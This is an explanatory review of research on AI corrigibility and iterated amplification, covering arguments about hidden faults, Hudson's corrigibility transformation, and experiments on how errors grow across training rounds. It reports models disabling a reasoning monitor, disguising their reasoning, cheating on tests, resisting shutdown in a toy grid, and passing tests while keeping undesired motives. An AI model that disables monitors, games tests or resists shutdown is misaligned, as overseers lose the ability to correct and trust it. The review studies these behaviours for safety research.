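In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen objects that developers can repair only the flaws they can see. He compares them to a shipbuilder with a new kind of cargo ship, who can test it only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builder soon fixes, but they don't show what happens when storm waves hit rusted bolts. Fixing only the problems found on the lake won't make the ship strong enough, so the builder also has to estimate the greatest stress that waves can cause, test each part separately, and allow for salt, sea life and human error.

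For an AI, the lake is the period when it has little control over its situation and hasn't thought much about improving itself. The ocean is a laboratory where it has helped to run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses human psychology to illustrate the faults that might appear only then:

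- A person may have a desire that stays dormant until they have the means to satisfy it.
- Habits that pleased parents and teachers may not survive a close look at whether they make sense.
- Someone who seeks the approval of an imagined mentor may learn to win arguments against the mentor, or stop asking once they think they know more.

Machine learning also makes the repairs harder. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but developers don't know whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. In the second case, they have also lost the evidence that the cause is still there.

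A corrigible model is supposed to warn its developers of problems. Gillen thinks it could report some faults, but for the changes that matter most it would be guessing about unfamiliar conditions, just as its developers are. A commenter asked about the period when the model has begun to meet those conditions and still wants to report what it notices. Gillen accepted that this could happen when a change is gradual, such as when a model slowly realises that it knows more than its overseer. He expected many other changes to be sudden, because people who examine a habit usually decide quickly whether to endorse it.

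The commenter answered that people often lose their religion gradually, after doubts have built up for a long time. Gillen thought this was a decent comparison, and likened the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early and sometimes succeeds. Iterated amplification may make gradual change more likely, since each round should take the model only a little beyond the conditions of the previous one. But H can't make the model's own insights come in small steps.

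### What better testing could add

Gillen considers three replies. The most modest is that every fault developers catch improves the odds, so they should keep improving their tools for looking inside models and predicting the effects of training. He agrees, but expects the gains to level off quickly once the obvious faults are gone. Developers would then have to decide whether to continue despite the remaining risk.

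A more ambitious plan is to go through every change of conditions slowly, while researchers keep searching for situations that make the model misbehave and train it on them. This is close to what Christiano wants from worst-case training. Gillen objects that the model would by then be a better researcher than any human, and could discover that it would rather not be corrigible, then recognise the tests and pass them. Going slowly also doesn't show whether a fix has addressed the cause of the misbehaviour.

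Developers can still hope to learn why a model misbehaved by reading its written reasoning, but that reasoning can't warn them of a desire that forms only once the model is able to get what it wants. Gillen adds that language models already do a lot of planning before they write a word, so a future model might consider how a thought would look before writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

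Gillen mainly expects developers to see some ambiguous warning signs, retrain until the signs disappear, and then give the model more freedom. In a recent parallel to the early part of this scenario, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. Tests still catch serious faults, and at least one company has acted on the results, but Gillen is worried about the models that pass.

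Gillen considers this route "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this judgement by listing faults that would survive every available test and asking how likely each one is. If the list had 50 independent faults, each with a 2% chance of being present, the chance of at least one would be 64%. He admits that the exercise can mislead, because people looking for faults may think up far-fetched ones and people who know how a system is meant to work may overlook real ones.

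The 64% also depends on the assumption behind Byrnes's million directions. If training has given the model a robust wish to be corrected, most of the 50 faults disappear together. A commenter asked why Gillen was so confident that no such wish would exist. Gillen answered that training and testing don't fully determine the model's motive, because many motives would produce the same good behaviour on the lake.

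Carlsmith (2025) argues more optimistically in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with strange motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Image classifiers, for example, can be reliable in ordinary use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He is somewhat reassured by how well current systems handle unfamiliar inputs, and thinks more powerful ones might also handle them well.

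This answers the claim that failure is nearly certain, but a method with many rounds needs each round to be very reliable. If each round has a 95% chance of producing a model that behaves safely under its new conditions, and the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 of 20 rounds go well is about 36%. Gillen's argument shows that good test results are weak evidence about behaviour under conditions the tests can't create. It leaves open how often hidden faults exist, because his estimate is a judgement that nobody has checked against a count of real faults.

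He does see one way for the iterative approach to turn out well. The engineers, or the AIs helping them, could realise that they can't find the remaining faults, pause development, and work on designs whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

### Harms withdraws part of the claim

Max Harms relied on the same basin in CAST (Corrigibility As Singular Target), a proposal to train an AI to be corrigible and nothing else. About a year after publishing it, he wrote that the basin picture makes careful iteration look easier than it is likely to be. He credited Gillen with convincing him.

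Harms argues that a nearly corrigible mind may be built very differently from a perfectly corrigible one, even though the two behave alike. Suppose that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible but that some come close. Such a network would seem to be near the bottom of the basin, but the last improvement would require an entirely different kind of system. A redesign that large could easily throw the AI out of the basin.

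Iterated amplification keeps the steps small in behaviour, because A_{n+1} learns to reproduce what H and the copies of A_n do. This doesn't ensure that they are small in the sense Harms cares about, since a model can have traits that its ordinary answers don't show. A harmless example is a preference for owls that survives ten generations without appearing in those answers.

Harms now expects the cycle of noticing and fixing flaws to stop working long before an AI is robustly corrigible, unless researchers have a good theory of how minds work. A mechanic who has stopped an engine's grinding noise can test-drive the car to check whether the fault is gone, but the equivalent test of a very powerful AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. With a good theory, developers could work out what else to measure before running that test, much as a mechanic can check an engine's fuel mixture from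 its exhaust.

Theory can fail too, as Harms found with his own formula for corrigibility. He had tried to define corrigibility as maximising a person's power, measured by how much better things go when the person's actions express their values than when they express other, randomly chosen values. The formula subtracts how well things go in the second case, so an AI can raise its score by making the world worse in the situations that count towards it. Harms found that this rewards an AI for ruining the universe whenever people's actions match their real values, which is most of the time. None of the researchers who read the proposal seem to have noticed, though he says few people checked the mathematics.

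He still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because it is simpler and a near miss may be recoverable. But the target isn't fully settled. In Harms (2026), *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, he reconsiders what a corrigible AI should do if the person it serves dies. He used to think it should leave a note and shut down, but now thinks it should stop acting and keep listening, because a mistake is easier to correct if the AI can still hear about it. If researchers disagree about cases like this, different overseers could steer successive models towards different targets.

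### Training that might backfire

*Against corrigibility*, a post from June 2026, argues that training directly for corrigibility could reduce it. Language models learn from human writing, including much about parents who fit their child with a kill switch. A model trained to accept one may conclude that it is the kind of thing nobody can trust, or that it should try to escape its developers' control. The post also argues that total deference isn't a normal human trait, so nobody knows what else will change when developers train for it.

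In the toy model, this would raise u, perhaps enough to remove the basin. The claim is a plausible guess about how models generalise, but the post offers no experiment on corrigibility. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning already pushes models away from human-like behaviour, which would make analogies with children a poor guide. Others defended corrigibility as a temporary property for a prototype that experts are still debugging. If the prototype wrongly believes that switching it off will cause a disaster, the experts still need it to switch off.

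*Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* (2026) claims that an AI that must never act against a person's wishes might try to change those wishes instead. This would affect whether the rounds converge, because it would move the basin of attraction while the AI remained nominally corrigible.

Byrnes's own later writing gives some reason to think that a disposition like corrigibility can last. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he describes Alex, who takes pride in being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan loses its appeal before he tries it. People sometimes act on such pride even when they are sure nobody will find out.

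This shows that the mechanism Christiano wanted can exist in a capable mind, but not that developers can build it or keep it intact. Alex may still play the trick if other motives are stronger. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if he came to approve of the wrong things. Another wondered whether an AI might start to seek the approval of its fellow AIs, whose values could then drift together. This second worry is especially relevant to iterated amplification, because most exchanges in a large tree are between copies of the model. Byrnes says he has no plan for building a safe AI from this idea.

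### A goal that accepts its own replacement

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how to turn almost any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates. In its main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way it passes a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile.

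Suppose that reaching the target earns 10 points, the detour to the button subtracts 1, and the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent's best strategy is to go straight to the target and refuse any request. If developers forbid refusal, it presses the button. If they offer a large reward for each shutdown it accepts, it stays around the tile to get a request.

Hudson's transformation has three parts:

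1. The agent gets a free option to refuse updates, so it has no reason to pay for another way of blocking them.
2. Developers score each action by what it would have earned under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, even when the agent accepts them.
3. They add a small bonus b for accepting, and pay the whole score as soon as the agent chooses, before it acts. The agent cares only about this immediate score.

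With b = 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformation works for every goal that doesn't value the agent's goal for its own sake. Until somebody requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal, provided its actions have the same effects whichever goal it holds. No other corrigible goal does better, judged by the original goal. Because the reward arrives before the action, the agent also gains nothing by tampering with its goal or how it is scored.

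An extension to successors lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating one that wouldn't pass corrigibility on. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain under its original goal. This is the closest thing to a proof of step 2 in Christiano's argument, that a corrigible agent prefers corrigible successors. But it assumes a known list of the actions that create successors that don't pass corrigibility on, and Hudson leaves the general definition of those actions to others.

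In the experiments, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended on a grid like the one above, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. On a second grid, where picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal, a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Given a way to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time when told to pass the tests and 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to 0.1%. The transformed goal made the models easier to stop, but they still cheated in 92% of cases.

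In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) gave Hudson $14,000 and called the transformation perhaps the clearest advance in recent work on corrigibility, though not a huge leap. The transformation is mainly attractive for iterated amplification because developers could apply it again in each round. A_{n+1} wouldn't have to inherit its corrigibility from A_n, so losses in one round needn't carry over to the next.

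An agent that misjudges the scores still makes the right choice under the transformation if its errors are smaller than the gaps between scores. Developers can widen the gap between accepting and refusing by raising b, but this doesn't widen the gap between going straight and pressing the button, which equals the score the agent loses by taking the detour. That gap nearly vanishes if an agent can block updates while losing almost no score, and Hudson warns that the transformation doesn't discourage blocking when the agent loses nothing by it.

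The proofs apply to an agent that actually pursues the transformed goal. Byrnes and Gillen doubt that training will produce the goal developers intend, and the theorems can't show whether it will. Hudson argues that the rewards should help even if the model isn't well described as pursuing a goal, because they always favour accepting updates. The experiment with language models put the goal in the prompt and involved no training, so it doesn't show whether the disposition would survive even one round of distillation.

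### Telling a wide basin from a narrow one

A model that passes every test of corrigibility could be in a wide basin, a narrow one, or none at all. Developers would learn more by training small, contained models to resist correction to different degrees, running ordinary rounds of amplification and distillation on them, and seeing which ones recover. If the only models to recover were those trained to be only slightly resistant, the basin would be narrow. In the toy model with u = 0.096, a run that starts at 0.45 recovers, but one that starts at 0.35 doesn't.

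Gillen's argument suggests a different comparison, in which developers could repair faults found in short, closely watched tasks, then measure the model on long projects that they never use for training. If failures become less common in both settings, the repairs are probably reaching the causes, but if they become less common only in the short tasks, developers are mostly teaching the model to pass those tasks.

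They could also plant faults and see whether the model reports them before the tests find them. If the basin argument is right, it will. Some of the faults should be ones the model has a reason to hide, like the exception for the supervisor's friend. A model that reports only the faults it has no reason to hide gives little evidence of a wide basin.

Simply watching corrigibility over many rounds is less informative than it sounds. Here are two runs of the toy model, both starting from full corrigibility:

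| Round | u = 0.096 | u = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The run in the middle column is settling at 0.6, while the run on the right, with u = 0.11, has no level above zero at which to settle. Yet the decline slows in both for the first 15 rounds. In the run on the right, the decline is slowest around round 19, at about 0.01 a round, and then the value falls faster until it reaches zero.

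## Experiments on small algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues first ran the whole loop in 2018, on puzzles where they could check every answer against the truth. The experiments show what happens to ordinary mistakes over a full course of training. They don't test corrigibility, since the model only names a number or a point in a graph. They are now dated, because they used small networks trained from scratch, on tasks far simpler than the ones the method is for.

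### A program in the overseer's place

In each task, the model receives a set of facts, such as all the edges of a graph, and answers questions about it. H, a hand-written program, looks up individual facts but never sees the whole set. According to OpenAI, every task has a direct solution that the experimenters pretended not to know.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
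| Permutation powers | Where does x end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Two jumps of half the length | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, given definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first wildcard with 0, then with 1 | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
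| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of the model, and the experimenters record every subquestion and final answer.
2. H′, the learned stand-in for H, trains on these records.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers a much larger number of questions, again with the model's help.
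4. The main model trains on the questions and final answers from process 3.

The puzzles start at size 8 (a shuffle of eight items, for example) and grow to size 64. The size goes up one step whenever the model reproduces at least 85% of its training answers. Half of the puzzles then have the new size, and the rest are mostly smaller. Ordinary supervised learning needed the same schedule to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, so the need for it isn't specific to amplification.

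### A shuffle applied thirteen times

Take a shuffle σ of the numbers 1 to 8 that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, and also sends 3 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 back to 3. The question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications. H uses the rule

$$\sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

To compute σ¹³(1) with k = 6, H first asks the model for σ⁶(1) and gets 4. H then asks for σ⁶(4) and gets 7. Finally, H looks up σ(7) itself and answers 2. The model later trains on the question "σ¹³(1)" with the answer 2, without the two intermediate answers.

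H can work out second and third powers alone, by looking up single moves. Powers 4 to 7 need the model's help at depth 1, powers 8 to 15 at depth 2, powers 16 to 31 at depth 3, and powers 32 to 63 at depth 4. The experimenters drew equal numbers of questions from these five bands.

If exactly one of the two subanswers in this task is wrong, the final answer is always wrong too, because a shuffle never sends two numbers to the same place. Suppose the model had wrongly said that six applications take 1 to 3. H would then have asked about 3, been told correctly that six applications bring it back to 3, looked up σ(3) and answered 5. In the tree equation, s is therefore 1 and the gain is 2.

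### Nearly as good as the true answers

On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as a model that Christiano and colleagues trained on the true answers. It needed slightly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because H′ and the model had to produce the training answers. Both kinds of training took the same wall-clock time, since a second machine produced the answers in parallel.

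Amplification required less input from the experimenters than supervised learning, which used tens of millions of correct answers, on the order of a thousand for each call that amplification made to H. The main model still trained on a vast number of questions, but the system generated the answers itself. Christiano and colleagues expected real tasks to need many more calls to H, because a person's way of splitting questions is much harder to predict than a short program's.

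The experiments aimed to match supervised learning while using less information. On five tasks, the rounds started from a model that answered at random, used no true answers to the full questions, and still led close to the intended fixed point. This result supports a claim about convergence. It is a measurement and not a proof, but nothing in the set-up guaranteed it.

### How accuracy moved during training

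For permutation powers, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each depth. Second and third powers came first, since H needs no help with them, and the amplified system soon got nearly all of them right. The other bands followed in order of depth. Two gaps appeared throughout:

- At any given depth, the model was less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to imitate.
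- The amplified system at depth d + 1 was slightly less accurate than the model at depth d, because it needs several correct answers from the model at once.

For example, if the model gets 98% of depth-3 questions right and its mistakes are independent, H gets two correct subanswers about 96% of the time at depth 4. These gaps are the δ and the gain of the depth recursion, and together they could have made the deeper answers useless.

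The errors didn't compound, and the schedule suggests why. The 85% test compares the model with its training answers, not with the truth, so it measures the distillation error, δ. A model could pass with δ as high as 15%, and if δ had stayed at 15%, the bound on the error would have exceeded 100% at depth 2. Accuracy dropped each time the puzzles got bigger, but then it recovered. Probably δ kept shrinking as training continued, and each improvement at one depth made the training answers for the next depth more accurate. With δ at 0.1%, the bound at depth 4 is only 3.1%.

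This recovery was possible because a network of this size can learn the tasks almost perfectly, and because the tree is only four levels deep. If a task left a permanent δ of 1%, the bound would be 31% at the same depth and higher for a deeper tree.

To make the teacher more stable, the experimenters also had H′ query an averaged version of the model instead of the latest one. Its weights were a running average over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training, out of 100,000 to 200,000 in a run. In the usual form of this technique, called Polyak averaging, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the average, so a change that lasts for one batch barely affects the answers the model learns from next. The average takes in about 63% of a lasting change after 1,000 batches and 95% after 3,000. Averaging can therefore keep brief fluctuations from feeding back into training, but it can't correct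 a steady drift.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that in early runs, averaging seemed to make training more stable without slowing learning much. They gave no figures for runs without averaging, so the size of its effect on stability is unknown.

### Overseers that fail on purpose

The overseer, H, never made a mistake in the 2018 experiments. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Richard Möhn's plan to adapt the published code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail at a chosen rate, and see when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers it. If the rounds removed failures by themselves, developers might not always need a separate step, such as voting, to remove them.

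Möhn began with the supervised version, using a tiny model and easy tasks. A run on permutation powers could reach nearly 100% accuracy in about 4,000 training steps, which made it practical to try many settings. Encouragingly, the model became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it, whereas in the 2018 runs the model always did worse than its teacher.

If the failures fell at random, distillation probably filtered them out, as it can when wrong answers are rare and scattered. For permutation powers, suppose H gives a wrong final answer 5% of the time and the model copies every failure. An answer at depth 4 depends on 31 decisions by H, and the chance that all 31 are right is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. If distillation instead filters out the failures in every round, H works from correct subanswers, so the amplified system is right 95% of the time at every depth and the model is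 right nearly always.

These figures are an illustration, not Möhn's measurements, and they assume that H's failures have no pattern. If H always went wrong on odd powers, the model would learn that error as readily as the correct rule.

Möhn reports that the remaining results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Christiano had funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn writes that the results weren't obviously good enough for the funding to continue, and that two other funds had turned down applications. The project stopped while the system still used supervised learning, so it never reached Christiano's preferred form of distillation, which is training for the overseer's approval.

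### Rounds with no overseer at all

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) later tested many more rounds on similar tasks, but without H, so no one split the questions. The researchers first trained a small network on easy problems with correct answers. In each round, the network then answered slightly harder problems and trained on its own answers together with the earlier data. The method depends on the network being able to go slightly beyond what it has practised, for example from 16-digit to 17-digit addition.

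Whether this worked depended on the task and on whether the experimenters filtered the answers:

| Task | Correct answers up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Near-perfect at 100 digits | Not needed |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 after 7 rounds | Near-perfect up to 9 by 9 |
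| Paths through a maze | 9 steps | Collapsed | Up to 30 steps |

Neither filter needed known correct answers. One removed answers that were much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the most common error was leaving something out. The other compared answers from several networks trained from different random starts and kept an answer only if most or all of the networks agreed on it. For 5-by-6-digit multiplication, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but answers on which at least four of five networks agreed were right 93.3% of the time.

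That is a much larger improvement than copies of one language model get from voting on estimates. The networks were trained separately, and a long multiplication can go wrong in so many ways that two networks rarely make the same mistake. The filter also has an advantage over H because it can discard a problem on which the networks disagree and use another, whereas H needs an answer to the specific subquestion.

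For mazes, Lee and colleagues also tried a checker that knew the map. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking that the path ended in the right place. Agreement among three networks worked about as well as the checker.

Without a good filter, training on wrong answers to n-digit problems made the network worse at problems with n + 1 digits, and training on its answers to those made it worse still. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. To find out what triggers one, they corrupted some of the network's training answers for reversed addition after round 5 or round 20, then ran five more rounds. The corruption did little harm up to a certain level, beyond which accuracy crashed.

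These measurements show the pattern of a basin of attraction. The basin was also wider at round 20 than at round 5, so the network tolerated larger errors in the later round. The toy equations do not capture this change because they keep the same gain in every round.

The kind of error also mattered. Replacing an answer with a random number did less harm than changing its last digits by one or dropping some of them, which are the mistakes the networks make on their own. Unlike random errors, these mistakes have a pattern that a network can learn. Deliberately misleading errors might do even more harm, but the experiment didn't include any.

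Individual mistakes could persist even when the rounds went well. Lee and colleagues rechecked the 19-digit problems that a network had answered wrongly and found that it got better at repeating its wrong answers in later rounds, though it still learned to add longer numbers. The mistakes stayed in the training data permanently, and the network learned them as exceptions. In a scheme where an H answers easy questions afresh, old mistakes at a fixed depth should disappear.

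### People in the overseer's place

All of these puzzles have undisputed answers that a computer can check. H makes no value judgements and needs no persuading, and the model has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues stated explicitly that their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. In 2018, OpenAI planned to later replace H with real people.

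The 2020 experiment by Ought on judging arguments in separate pieces tested people on part of that job, with no machine learning involved. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other people each judged single steps without reading the review. The method accepted a claim only if every step looked sound. Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, the results were:

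| What the judges had | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 69% | 42% |

Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought also picked the best rule for combining judgements in each row after seeing the data. With three other settings, accuracy in the bottom row was 67%, 59% and 55%. The difference between 65% and 69% is only two claims, and Ought didn't consider it established that the deeper trees did better.

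H makes many mistakes here, unlike the program used in 2018, which made none. The people disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe whatever they read. In one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. This mistake comes from H rather than from a copy of H, so better distillation would preserve it.

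Some of the failures came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other remarks in the review made their ages clear (one was a college graduate), but these were hard to condense into a short quotation. A slightly longer quotation would have settled some of the disputed claims. For others, the relevant remarks were scattered across the review, so a judge who saw only one piece of it could not have known the answer.

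## Language models trained on their own improved answers, and chains of AI overseers

Researchers now run loops like the 2018 one on pretrained language models. For amplification, a model uses extra computation to improve an answer. Training then teaches it to give the improved answer without that computation. Most of these loops have no H, and many don't split questions, so they mainly provide evidence about how errors grow or shrink.

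### Fixing and breaking answers

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement. A model solves a mathematics problem, then reads its full solution and solves the problem again. The prompt labels the solution "a previous attempt" and doesn't indicate whether it is right. In each revision, the model sees only the attempt immediately before it. A chain consists of a first attempt and ten revisions.

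Let acc_k be the share of questions that the k-th attempt gets right. Suppose each revision fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{k+1} = f + (1 - f - b)\,\mathrm{acc}_k,$$

and accuracy tends to f/(f + b), the level at which fixes and breaks cancel out. The distance from that level shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − b per revision, so this factor is the gain. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the gain is 0.65 and the limit is about 86%:

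| Attempt | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 86.9% |
| 6 | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| 11 | 85.4% | 85.8% |

The model that starts at 90% accuracy gets worse, although it is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. It starts with nine right answers for every wrong one, so the first revision breaks 4.5% of all answers and fixes only 3%.

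Wu and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two mathematics contests. Its first attempts were right 53.8% of the time.

| What the model reads before revising | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted limit | Accuracy after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its full previous solution | 3.8% | 2.0% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
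| Only its previous final answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

An irrelevant solution produced by far the most fixes, but it also produced so many breaks that accuracy fell.

The rates in the top row imply a gain of about 0.94. If they were constant, ten revisions would raise accuracy only to about 59%, but it reached 63.6%. This is probably because questions differ in difficulty. The model may fix the easy mistakes in the first few revisions and then make little progress on the rest, which lowers the average fix rate over the whole chain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same equation but accounts for these differences by giving each question its own two rates.

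### What distillation does to the limit

The training step uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. In each round, the current model writes a first solution and a revision. The teacher reads the first solution and guides a student that sees only the question. The teacher also reads the revision and guides a student that has seen only the first solution. The student therefore learns to answer and revise as if it were one step further along the chain.

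Wu and colleagues proved that if this training is exact, the model's k-th attempt after n rounds has the same distribution as the original model's (n + 1)k-th attempt. After three rounds, for example, the new model's first attempt matches the original's fourth, and its second matches the original's eighth. With more rounds, the first attempt approaches what the original model would produce if it revised forever. Another revision would not change that distribution, so it is a fixed point, as HCH is for a person who consults copies of themselves.

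A third training term speeds this up by giving the teacher the revision while it guides a student that gets only the question. With equal weights on the three terms, the first attempt after ten exact rounds corresponds on average to about the original model's 38th attempt, compared with its 11th without the third term.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Training reproduces the target distribution over whole solutions. Real training adjusts the model token by token, on student answers of at most 1,024 tokens.
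- The original model remains the teacher in every round.
- For convergence, the chain of revisions must gradually forget where it started. A model that always repeated its previous solution would keep its first errors forever, like the H who passes on the machine's answer unchanged.

The theorem also implies that exact distillation helps the first attempt only if revision helps the original model. In the worked example, the model that starts at 90% would fall to 86% through distillation. The rounds converge, but the original model's values of f and b determine the limit.

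If distillation also loses one percentage point of accuracy in every round, accuracy settles 0.01/(f + b) below the limit it would otherwise reach. This gap is about 3 points in the worked example and about 17 points with the rates measured for Qwen3-4B. A model that revises slowly takes longer to undo old errors, so more of them accumulate.

The frozen teacher's role is similar to H's, since it treats answers the same way in every round. But each revision builds on one earlier solution, whereas H may combine ten subanswers, any of which could be wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the multiplication by k that makes deep trees fragile.

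### Results on three models

Wu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on questions from five mathematics contests, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. The average accuracies were:

| Model size (parameters) | Original, first attempt | Original, ten revisions | Trained, first attempt | Trained, ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
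| 4 billion | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

Training alone added an average of 5.79 percentage points to the first attempt. Training and revision together added 13.89.

Part of the gain is specific to the questions the models trained on. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on one contest and tested on three others, it gained 2.4 or 3.1 points, depending on the training contest.

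Repeating the loop helped because the better model wrote better solutions for the teacher to read in the next round, as is supposed to happen in amplification. One comparison gave the teacher solutions from either the latest model or the original one. On the 2026 AIME, a contest for American school students, accuracy after ten revisions was 83.3% with the latest model's solutions and 74.4% with the original's.

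Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score on the two contests in the earlier table from 53.8% to 59.6%, about halfway to the predicted limit. This doesn't test the theorem's predicted speed, because each of the 100 training updates used only 32 questions and was a much smaller step than an exact round.

All of these results rely on an answer key to define what counts as a fix or a break. Nobody has such a key for how much extra waiting a cheaper tram line is worth. If a revision made a transit plan more persuasive but less faithful to H's priorities, the change would not show up in f or b.

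### When the majority is wrong

Other methods train a model on whichever answer it gives most often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can reinforce mistakes. When the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the attempts that repeat it. The wrong answer then has a larger majority in the next vote, and the model becomes harder to correct.

A model's majority answer is most often wrong on the problems it can learn the most from. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), Qwen3-4B attempted 29,434 problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, no answer appeared more than six times. More than a quarter of these hard problems had no answer with at least half the votes. When there was such an answer, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 87% across all the problems.

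The remedy in that work is to write easier problems that isolate parts of a hard one. The model's most common answer made up 77% of its attempts on these, compared with 54% on the hard problems. This makes votes on the parts more usable, although copies of the model can also agree on a wrong answer.

Training a model on revised answers can sometimes correct its most common answer when that answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues found six questions out of 30 on which the original model's most common answer was wrong. The original model was right in 5.7% of its attempts on these six, compared with 5.0% for a model trained on majority votes and 12.8% for one trained on revisions. After training on revisions, the most common answer was correct on two of the six questions and still wrong on the other four.

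Training on wrong majority answers doesn't always cause a collapse, however. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a model trained on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answers to those problems were still wrong, but its scores on two other sets of contest problems had improved. The paper proposes that, because there were so few problems, the model fitted them locally without changing how it reasoned in general. Larger training sets may not offer the same protection.

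### Harder problems in every round

Wu and colleagues kept the questions fixed, but iterated amplification is meant to reach harder ones. Lee and colleagues moved their small networks on to harder problems, and on several tasks they had to filter the networks' answers to prevent error avalanches. For multiplication, combining filters based on length and on agreement between networks worked best.

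Some tasks needed no filter. Networks that started with strings of up to ten digits learned to copy or reverse strings of more than 120. They could also take larger steps as training went on, which let Lee and colleagues reach 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But Lee and colleagues chose the steps by checking accuracy against known answers, which H wouldn't have.

In reversed addition, networks that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums did worse on both 11- and 12-digit sums when they trained on a larger set of their own answers. A larger set contains more varied mistakes, so the network is less likely to learn them as isolated exceptions. The effect of the amount of data was unclear for networks that started above 98%.

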